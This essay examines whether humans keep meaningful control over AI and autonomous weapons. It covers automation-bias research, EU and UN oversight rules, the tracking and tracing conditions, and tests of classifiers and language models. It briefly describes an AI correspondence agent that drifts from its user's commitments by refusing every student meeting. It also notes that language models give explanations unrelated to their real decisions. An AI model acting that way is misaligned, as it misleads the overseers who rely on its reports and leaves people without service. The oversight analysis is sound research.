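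Expertise helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but perhaps less than one would hope. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital would choose these experienced readers to supervise such a system, yet they misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

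A more recent review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, covered 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. It links automation bias to professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard it is to verify an answer, as well as to over-trust.

Even so, the human sometimes helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to fall short when it was the AI. This counts against requiring a human to approve the decisions of a system that outperforms her if the purpose of control is safety, but less so if the purpose is dignity.

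### Training and better design

Defenders can reply that these experiments show how people perform when they are badly equipped. Horowitz and Scharre made training and design part of control from the start, so an untrained operator with a poor screen fails their test, and that failure is no reason to abandon it.

Some evidence supports them. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and faster with a sound or vibration than with a visual warning alone. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. Over-reliance was worst among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore do harm by making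 operators confident too early.

Designers can also build interfaces that make people think before they agree with an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such interfaces, for example by making people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's answer. Among 199 participants, the interfaces reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. People also liked these designs less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Romeo and Conti warn that technical or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff.

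For weapons, Enemark suggests slowing the machine's processing so that it doesn't overwhelm the operator. He also describes a "green-light" arrangement, with a presumption against attacking any target that the AI recommends. Both would help prevent hasty decisions, but they give up some of the speed that armies buy these systems for.

Boredom is a harder problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they need to handle one. She cited evidence that even motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Making the machine more reliable makes this worse. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing when the fault lies in the screen or the training, but much weaker when the job consists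 of waiting for something that almost never happens. In either case, a training certificate doesn't show that an operator can intervene, so the inspector has to test trained operators on the real system, late in a shift.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act makes much of this list a legal duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

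Article 14 clearly covers four of the five questions. It doesn't name the fifth, time, although one can argue that a person with two seconds per decision can't oversee a system "effectively". It also doesn't set a share of errors that the overseer must catch, and a recruiter who is fully aware of automation bias can still have it.

The rule does not yet apply to most of the systems it will cover. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

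The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argues that oversight can then make a faulty tool look acceptable and shift the blame onto frontline staff. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the tool. A defender of the operator test can accept this demand, since the test requires the same evidence.

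### Human control in the UN weapons talks

Diplomats in Geneva have moved away from the word "meaningful". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, calls instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would have states provide understandable interfaces, train personnel in the weapons' limits, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. It also lists limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks, which fall under control through military planning.

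The draft is weaker on intervention. Under it, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself, so a weapon that no operator can stop might still comply. No text that permits some autonomous weapons can meet Asaro's demand for a human decision on each attack.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to keep the detailed measures on human control in a later draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also defends the draft's requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. States cut those four words from the report they adopted in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report still affirms that compliance with international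 law requires human control and judgement. But an operator can hardly understand a weapon that behaves unpredictably, so the cut removes support for the understanding that helps make her control worth having.

States also interpret the remaining words differently. Türkiye said they should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. At a later preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said human control was important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control. Austria warned at the same meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. If each state decides what counts as control, inspectors have no common standard to apply.

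The review conference of November 2026 didn't settle this. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution approved the month before.

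The talks also leave out software that only recommends targets, because a human still approves the strike. In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the security analyst Jean-Marc Rickli calls the agenda "very narrow" for this reason, and says that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran this year. That number alone doesn't show that anyone was careless, because the time available for each target depends on how many people reviewed them. Fifty people working twelve hours each would have 36 minutes per target, while five would have less than four. To judge whether the reviewers were deciding or merely approving, one would need to know how many there were, what they saw, and how often they rejected a recommendation.

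## Checking whether the system responds to human reasons

An operator who has no time to decide anything fails the checks that Sharkey and Asaro propose, but on the reason-responsiveness account, this alone doesn't show that the system is out of human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a tracking condition, which they consider necessary for meaningful human control: the behaviour of the whole system would change if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts were different. A weapon with a working abort button would fail this condition if neither the weapon nor its operator could tell a convoy from a line of tractors.

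### Recognising reasons and acting on them

The tracking condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, the kind of control Sam had when he shot the mayor for his own reasons. To have it, a person must act from a decision process that responds to reasons, which involves recognising them and reacting to them. Someone can recognise a reason without being able to act on it. For example, a man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go, but still be unable to leave the house.

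The process could be held to a strict or a lenient standard of responsiveness. The strict standard requires the person to notice and act on a sufficient reason whenever there is one. This would excuse too many people, such as a man who knows he should finish a report but goes to the pub. His colleagues blame him because he failed to act on a sufficient reason. The lenient standard requires only one possible situation in which the person would act on such a reason. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates why this is too weak with a shoplifter who would put the goods back if he faced thirty days in jail, but not if he faced sixty. He meets the lenient standard, but his responses make so little sense that one doubts he understands reasons at all, so he still doesn't seem responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns".

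Their solution, *moderate reasons-responsiveness*, sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. The person must recognise a pattern of reasons that other people can make sense of, including some moral ones. But the process only has to react to a sufficient reason by doing otherwise in one possible situation. They argue that a process that can react to one such reason has a general capacity to react to others. The man in the pub would have left if his house were on fire, so he can't claim that he was unable to leave for the report.

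This is a reasonable standard for blaming people but a bad one for approving machines. A car that detected every child on the road but braked for them only in bright sunshine would come close to passing, because it would regularly recognise the reason to brake and sometimes react to it. When a human driver brakes for one child, we can assume she was able to brake for the next, but we can infer little from a car's braking at noon about whether it would brake at dusk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't discuss this difference, but their version of the condition is stricter about reactions, since it requires the right action in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances".

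### From one mind to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes inside one person's head. To apply their account to weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the idea that the mind can extend beyond the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this idea in 1998 with the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. They argued that his notebook does the job of a memory and should count as part of his mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that, if so, control over an action can also extend into artefacts, and a weapon can be part of the process through which people decide and act.

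Otto's notebook doesn't give much support for treating a weapon system as part of its commander's mind. Otto carries the notebook everywhere, trusts it without a second thought and wrote the entries himself, whereas a commander didn't write her weapon's software and usually can't read it. Someone could easily accept the notebook as part of Otto's memory and still reject the claim about the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say only that their account may follow "if we consider" such systems part of the decision process.

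They probably don't need such a strong claim. Suppose a museum director tells the night guards to clear the building if they smell smoke, and one night they do so while she is asleep. The visitors leave for her reasons, and would have stayed if there had been no smoke. We can accept this without believing that the guards are part of her mind. Tracking can be defended in the same way, as a standard for arranging people and machines so that what happens depends on human reasons.

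But this weaker argument doesn't show who is responsible. A weapon can respond well to human reasons without its commander being answerable for what it does, so the account also needs the tracing condition.

The test applies to a *sociotechnical system*, meaning a device together with the people, rules, training and surroundings it works with. So the device itself doesn't have to understand anything. Engineers designed level-crossing barriers to come down when a train approaches because they knew trains could hit people, but the barrier itself needs only a sensor.

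The disadvantage is that someone has to decide where the system ends. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, notes that a boundary is easier to draw around a drone or a tank. If the boundary is wide enough, almost anything eventually responds to human reasons. For example, a discriminatory hiring program would pass if the system included the court that bans it five years later. An inspector should therefore decide beforehand what the system includes and require it to respond before the harm occurs.

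### Nozick's two conditionals

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where it is part of a definition of knowledge. In *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (2021) draws an analogy between his model of responsibility and Nozick's model of knowledge.

Nozick wanted to explain why a true belief with good evidence can still fall short of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an adapted example. Someone watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final leaves to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. She comes back, sees Federer about to win, and turns off the television, convinced that he is the champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed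 the same thing if he had lost.

Now replace the viewer with a method M, such as a drone's sensors and software. Let P be the claim that children are present at the target, and let M(P) mean that the method reports P. The method tracks P if two things hold:

1. ¬P □→ ¬M(P). If there were no children, the method would not report any.
2. P □→ M(P). If there were children, the method would report them.

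The symbol ¬ means "not", and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The boxed arrow is stronger than the ordinary "if … then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. If the second condition used the ordinary version, a broken detector would satisfy it on any day when no children were present. Whether the detector satisfies Nozick's version depends on what it would do if children were present.

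Both conditionals are necessary. A detector that always reports children satisfies the second but fails the first, which makes the weapon useless. One that never reports children satisfies the first but fails the second, so the weapon could kill them.

The conditionals also distinguish control from coincidence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare a system that tracks reasons to a column of mercury that rises and falls with the temperature of a room. Suppose a drone spares hospitals, as its commander wishes, but only because its manufacturer thought that striking them would waste expensive missiles. The drone's behaviour matches the commander's reasons but doesn't track them, because it would stay the same if her reasons changed and the manufacturer's didn't.

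### Tracking the facts and the reasons

Nozick's conditionals connect a method to facts, but control also requires a connection to what people want and value. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore call for "dual tracking". The system must give people a correct picture of the situation, and also follow the relevant moral reasons and put them into effect.

We can write the second demand in the same form. Let R be a good reason to hold fire, and H the system's holding fire. If R applied, the system would hold fire (R □→ H), and if R didn't apply, R would no longer keep it from firing. The second conditional is looser than Nozick's because other reasons not to shoot may still apply.

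A system can meet either demand and fail the other. For example, software might decide which patients in an emergency department see a doctor first. One version accurately assesses how ill everyone is, but ignores the reason for having a queue and puts the best-insured patients first. Another puts the sickest first, as the staff intend, but doesn't detect heart attacks in women, so it ranks some patients on false information. The usual remedy is to change the instructions in the first case and to improve the data or sensors in the second.

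The two demands also affect each other, because new facts can change which reasons apply. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, people at a target who were thought to be children turn out to be young men carrying explosives. A commander may then have a new reason to attack. A system with a fixed rule against attacking groups of small figures wouldn't follow her change of mind, even if its sensors identified everyone correctly.

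Meeting both demands doesn't make a system good. A weapon can respond perfectly to a commander who wants to break the law, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a weapon satisfies the tracking condition. Whose reasons are relevant is a separate dispute.

### The husky and the wolf

The best-known example of failed tracking is a program that distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it gave good results but had learned to detect snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow.

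Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained the program badly on purpose to find out whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the program answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The experiment shows that a program can learn the wrong feature, but not how often this happens by accident.

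Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose there are 100 photographs of wolves, 95 of them in snow, and 100 of huskies, 5 of them in snow. A program that only detects snow would do this:

| | In snow | Not in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 95, all labelled "wolf" (right) | 5, all labelled "husky" (wrong) |
| Huskies | 5, all labelled "wolf" (wrong) | 95, all labelled "husky" (right) |

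The program labels 190 of the 200 photographs correctly, which is 95%, but it scores 0% on both huskies in snow and wolves without snow. In a colder place where 90 of the 100 huskies were in snow, the same program's overall score would fall to 52.5%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

When the program correctly labels a wolf in the snow, whether it meets Nozick's first conditional depends on what we imagine in the wolf's place. If we imagine a husky standing in the same spot, the program would still have answered "wolf", so the conditional fails. But if we imagine an ordinary husky photograph from this collection, there is probably no snow in it, so the program would have answered "husky" and the conditional seems to hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this problem by requiring the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", with snow and with green vegetation. Without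 that requirement, the snow detector could pass if we considered only typical photographs.

### What the condition allows and excludes

Tracking doesn't require an operator to do anything while the system is running. The people whose reasons matter may have acted months earlier, when they designed the system or wrote its rules. Nathan Wood defends the related conclusion that armies can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time. The tracking account differs most sharply from Asaro's view on this point, because he wants a human to decide on each attack.

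In practice the disagreement was smaller in 2018. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought Asaro and Sharkey were right that the robots of the time couldn't track the reasoning that the law of war requires. A robot would have to distinguish civilians from fighters, and also from civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance. If a robot of that time started attacks without supervision in a chaotic environment, it would not be under meaningful human control. Better machines could change that verdict, but Asaro's objection would remain.

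People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. Suppose an automated car can't cope with pedestrians and cyclists. The city could give such cars separate lanes, so that they never meet either. The software is as limited as before, but the system as a whole now does what people have reason to want, which is to avoid hitting anyone.

The same logic could apply to the snow detector. A wildlife park might keep its wolves on a snowy hillside and its huskies in a heated barn, and the program would then label every animal correctly. Whether the park's system tracks the difference between the animals depends on how reliably they are kept apart. If the keepers check the fences and would switch the program off when a husky got out, the system responds to that difference through them, but it doesn't if the animals just happen to be in the right places. An inspector of separate lanes should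 likewise find out what happens when a barrier breaks.

However, causing a system's behaviour isn't enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that doesn't track reasons with a person acting under the influence of strong drugs or a phobia. The person has causal control because their mind produces the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't respond to reasons as it should. Article 36's button-presser is in a similar position. Good results aren't enough either, even when the goal is worthwhile, so the snow detector would fail this check even if it had been right every time so far.

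### How much responsiveness is enough

No sensor is perfect, so no system could pass a test that required correct responses in every possible situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for machine-learning systems that work with probabilities, and suggest a "reasonable threshold" for each purpose. They say the threshold depends on the setting but don't specify where it lies. A robot that cares for patients should be more responsive to signs of distress than one that serves customers in a shop.

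The threshold should apply to each situation that matters morally rather than to the average. The snow detector would meet a requirement of 90% overall but fail a requirement of 90% in each such situation, including huskies in snow. A weapon therefore needs separate figures for children, people who are surrendering and medical vehicles, however rare they are in the test data. The acceptable figure can also differ between the two kinds of error, because an army usually loses only an opportunity when the system wrongly reports children, but children may die when it fails to report them.

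*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) proposes representing each person's reasons, such as obeying traffic law, as a mathematical function and using these functions to score the paths a car could take. Engineers can adjust how much each person's priorities weigh, and an extra term discourages paths that leave anyone out entirely. This is useful because it makes the trade-offs visible, but whoever sets the weights still has to decide how much a cyclist's comfort matters relative to a passenger's time.

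Some trade-offs may not have a correct answer. Kozlovski argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) that reasons sometimes fail to settle what to do, and that this makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. Suppose two patients have equally strong but very different claims to the last bed. If the software picks one, an inspector can't say that the reasons required the other. Perhaps we can ask only that the software exclude the clearly worse options and leave the rest to a person. The reasons wouldn't determine that person's choice either, so she couldn't use tracking to check whether it was right.

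### Verifying it in a machine-learning system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* takes this strictly, so the condition isn't met if nobody can establish that the system is responsive. This makes sense as a rule for approving systems, because the people at risk shouldn't have to rely on responsiveness that nobody has shown. It is odd as a claim about what control is, though, because a system can respond to reasons before anyone shows that it does, just as a working smoke alarm responds to smoke before anyone tests it.

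A high score on test data isn't enough to show that a system responds to human reasons. Besides the husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues studied a program with a flaw that nobody had planted. It sorted texts about atheism from texts about Christianity, and the standard collection of messages used to train it contained irrelevant clues, such as headers and authors' names. The program scored 94.0% on test messages from the same collection but 57.3% on pages from religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained after people had removed many of the clues, scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the websites, so choosing by test score would have meant choosing the program that did worse on the websites.

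One remedy is to look for the features a program relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues developed a method that explains a single prediction by changing parts of the input and seeing which changes affect the answer. They tried it on 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students first saw ten of the husky program's answers, two of them wrong, and 10 of the 27 trusted the program. After they saw which parts of the images it had used, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the flaw was blatant. Everyone also knows that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, whereas even a specialist may not know whether a highlighted patch in a medical scan is a symptom or an artefact.

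Asking the program for its reasons is less reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that had no influence on its decision. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the reasons and the circumstances and checked whether the decisions changed. They tested models that take in both images and text on a scenario in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. Most of the experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway when the road was clear.

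Without any stated reasons, the models never overtook in 30 attempts per set-up. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reasons, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, with safety always first. The largest model, GPT-4.1, overtook in all 30 attempts when it was also instructed to reason in steps, while the smallest did so in at most 11. The stated reasons changed the decisions, but it is less clear whether they improved them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that automated cars should always obey all traffic rules, and by that standard the models did better without the stated reasons.

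In the second stage, an oncoming car approached and the researchers varied the details. Their statistical model gives these chances of overtaking when one detail changes and the others stay at their starting values:

| Change | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| The oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another car is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
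| The car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| The model must keep its explanation to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the oncoming car as one would hope. Its response to the hurried passenger surprised the researchers but is defensible, because being in a hurry is a poor reason to take a risk. The last row is more troubling, because the length of the explanation had the largest effect. On an empty road the effect reversed, and the chosen set-up overtook in 97% of attempts with short explanations and 77% with unlimited ones. Suryana and colleagues think a short limit leaves the model less room to reason. That may be true, but cyclists and passengers have no interest in how long the explanation is, so its length should not affect the decision to overtake.

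The study covers one manoeuvre and three models from one family, and newer models were already available when the researchers ran it. We can therefore infer little about current systems from its results, but the method can be used on any model, and it tests Nozick's conditionals about as directly as possible. Asking people whether they feel in control doesn't test those conditionals. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' impressions with measures of behaviour, which can show whether the two agree. A driver's impression alone can't show this, because she might feel entirely in control of a car that has never encountered a cyclist at dusk.

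Testing also takes many cases. The invented collection has only five photographs of huskies in snow. Even if a better program got all five right, its true failure rate on such photographs could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would have to pass about 300 such tests without an error, and the tests would have to resemble the photographs the program will be used on. An inspector can't test every possible situation this thoroughly, but can test the ones that matter most, restrict the system to conditions like those in the tests, and test again whenever the software changes.

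Tests of single decisions can still miss failures that build up over time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss an AI agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It may respond well to her immediate reasons, such as a reason to decline a low-priority request, but miss her longer-term commitments. Suppose she has always made time for students, but during a busy month the agent politely turns down every student who asks for a meeting. An inspector who checked the refusals one by one would approve them all, because each is defensible, and the leader would not find out until students stopped asking.

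## Checking whether a human understands the system and answers for it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one human in the design or use of a system to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for its effects. Suppose a town inherits a flood barrier from a firm that has since closed. The barrier shuts whenever the river threatens the houses and otherwise stays open for boats, so it responds to the residents' reasons. But nobody at the town hall knows how its software determines when to shut it, and nobody there expects to answer for it. The barrier therefore fails the tracing condition and, on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, is not under meaningful human control, however well it works.

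### Owning a decision process

Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent has guidance control over an action only if the process behind it is responsive to reasons and is the agent's own. A brainwashed person may respond sensibly to reasons, but they are the reasons of whoever did the brainwashing. A process becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. To do that, she has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of this, and she has to base these beliefs on her evidence.

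People can take responsibility for a process that happens partly outside their own minds. For example, someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin knows that the result is random, so she can't blame the coin if things turn out badly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine ownership with the idea, common in the philosophy of responsibility, that a person who can't respond to reasons now may still be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be too drunk to react, but we blame her because, while still sober, she chose to drink knowing that she would drive home. If someone secretly drugged a driver's tea, the same reasoning can clear her, because responsibility traces back to that person.

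Responsibility can also trace back to whoever set up a choice. In a well-known example, a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the threat. An operator whose screen offers two bad options and one second to decide is in a similar position, so an investigator should ask who designed the screen.

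The drunk driver example involves one person at two times, but an AI system may have designers, programmers, commanders and operators, and a machine may make some of the decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore have to extend the idea to several people and to machines. We trace the drunk driver's responsibility after an accident, but their condition has to hold while the system is in use, even if nothing goes wrong. They want there to be people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame if it occurs.

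### What the human has to understand

At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must meet both of these demands:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

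Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. She would need to compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of human-operated weapons, and judge whether it could comply with the law in that particular place. She would also have to know how much supervision the mission needs, whether her staff could switch the drone off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Official procedures may require all this of her, but that doesn't show she can do it.

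The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet. A commander who had a good manual but never opened it was in a position to understand her weapon, so she can't plead ignorance afterwards. That is a reasonable standard for blame, but a manual she hasn't read doesn't help her prevent harm. An inspector should check whether she actually understands the weapon, perhaps by asking her to predict what it would do in twenty situations, including some where tests have shown it fails.

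The drone that learned to treat slow columns of vehicles as convoys shows how an inspector could apply the condition before any harm occurs. If nobody understood that the drone's behaviour could change in this way, it failed the condition on the day it went into service, weeks before it destroyed the tractors. If the engineers understood this and expected to answer for it, the drone may have met the condition, and the families would then know whom to question.

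### Programmers who know and commanders who answer

A single person has to meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does. The programmers of a weapon are well aware of its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions properly. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it. The army as a whole has the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, yet the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

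For example, suppose the weapon often mistakes tractors for military trucks. The programmer knows this, and might insist on warning the army if she thought the resulting deaths would be partly her fault, but she doesn't think so and sees no reason to act. The commander would keep the weapon away from farmland, but doesn't know about the mistakes.

The example depends on a strict reading of the condition. Programmers are surely *in a position* to understand that others may blame them, since anyone could point it out, so they might meet both demands as the definition is worded. But when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the case, they require somebody to be "aware" that people will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. This version is better because people rarely act on a responsibility they haven't noticed.

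An army can bring understanding and responsibility together by teaching commanders what the weapon can't do or by convincing programmers that they share responsibility for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite work suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences, and they doubt that a legal duty alone will change this.

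An inspector can check whether the people who understand the weapon are also the ones who answer for it by asking everyone separately who would have to answer if it killed the wrong people. If the programmers all name the commanders, the inspector should find out whether the commanders know what the programmers know.

### The duty to check before relying on a system

Many aircraft carry a system that can steer them away from a collision and coordinate the manoeuvre with the other aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to it. They may override it in some circumstances, such as when the other pilot has obviously overridden their own system. A pilot who discovers during the emergency that he can't override the system may have no time left to avoid the crash.

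Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that such a pilot may still be responsible, because he should have checked. Before relying on a system, a user must find out, or have someone else find out, whether it will let him do what he ought to do. Van den Hoven calls this a "meta-task responsibility", since it is a duty to make sure one can carry out one's other duties. If the pilot could have checked and didn't, responsibility can trace back to that failure, even though he was "locked in" by the time of the collision.

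No pilot can check everything himself, so he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them approved a faulty part that the pilot had no reason to doubt, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers therefore have a matching duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

This is a useful standard for AI systems that an organisation buys from someone else. If a hospital signs a contract that forbids it to test a diagnostic system on its own scans, it has limited what its doctors can check before they see the first patient. The vendor who wrote that clause and the manager who accepted it both bear some responsibility. The check also has to be repeatable, because a software update can change what the system does.

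### Whether one person is enough

Requiring "at least one" human to understand the system and answer for it seems a low standard for a company with 50,000 employees. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) write "at least one, ideally more" in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, and they allow several people to be in control to different degrees. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, who studies human-robot interaction, says that "at least one" often means organisations and groups in practice, and that all the people and organisations involved should be aware of their responsibility. If they aren't, he thinks they must admit that the system is no longer under meaningful control.

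The opposite worry is that no single person can understand enough of a complicated system. A car's cameras, maps and braking software may come from three suppliers, each of which understands only its own product. But the tracing condition concerns what the car can do and what may happen when people use it. A chief engineer might know that the car often fails to detect motorcyclists at dusk without being able to read the camera's code. If nobody knows this much about the whole car, the car should fail the condition.

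Perhaps a safety board could have the required understanding as a group, even if no member has it alone. This may be the best that a large organisation can do, but it is still worth looking for an individual who has it, because each member of a board can assume that somebody else has understood the report.

A more serious problem is that the two demands require understanding but not power. A junior engineer might know exactly how the car fails and that people will blame her, but be unable to delay its launch. She seems to satisfy the definition, even if the managers who could delay the launch understand nothing. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) avoids this by describing tracing as the presence of one or more humans who are "able to exert control" and bear moral responsibility. Her presence alone wouldn't meet that description.

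### Scapegoats

A company could also try to meet the condition by appointing someone to take the blame. It could give every driver a manual listing the car's faults and have her sign a statement that she is responsible at all times. On paper, she understands the system and knows she will answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because the human absorbs the blame for a system she had little power to control.

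TU Delft's interview opens with the death of Jeremy Banner in Florida in March 2019. He had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot about ten seconds before a truck turned in front of him, and the car drove under its trailer at full speed. Abbink says manufacturers such as Tesla hold the driver responsible at all times, but that in many such accidents a human can't realistically intervene in time.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the condition refers to *legitimate* moral reactions. If a driver couldn't realistically have prevented a crash, and hadn't put herself in that position through an earlier fault, it would be wrong to blame her, so her signature doesn't help meet the condition. This reply seems right, but an inspector then needs a separate view of when blame is fair before applying the condition.

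Public opinion may not supply one. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver named Robyn. In all of them, her car drives itself well for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks her to take over immediately. She doesn't, and the car crashes. In one story she has been watching the road attentively, and in the others she has been choosing a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

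Participants rated how aware Robyn was of the situation and how able she was to deal with it. They then rated how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash, each from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the car scored about 65 points lower than Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. Participants recognised that distraction made her less able to take control, but this hardly affected how responsible they held her. A ten-point drop in her rated ability was associated with a drop of only 0.7 points in her rated responsibility, which was not statistically significant. They also blamed her about as much for letting her mind wander as for deliberately doing something else.

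Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable because a driver's responsibility should match her ability to control the car. But her ability at the moment of the crash isn't all that matters, because we can also blame her for earlier choices. A driver who decides to read the news while supervising her car has made such a choice, much as the drunk driver did. The participants' verdict is harder to defend when her mind merely wandered, and hardest when she was paying full attention.

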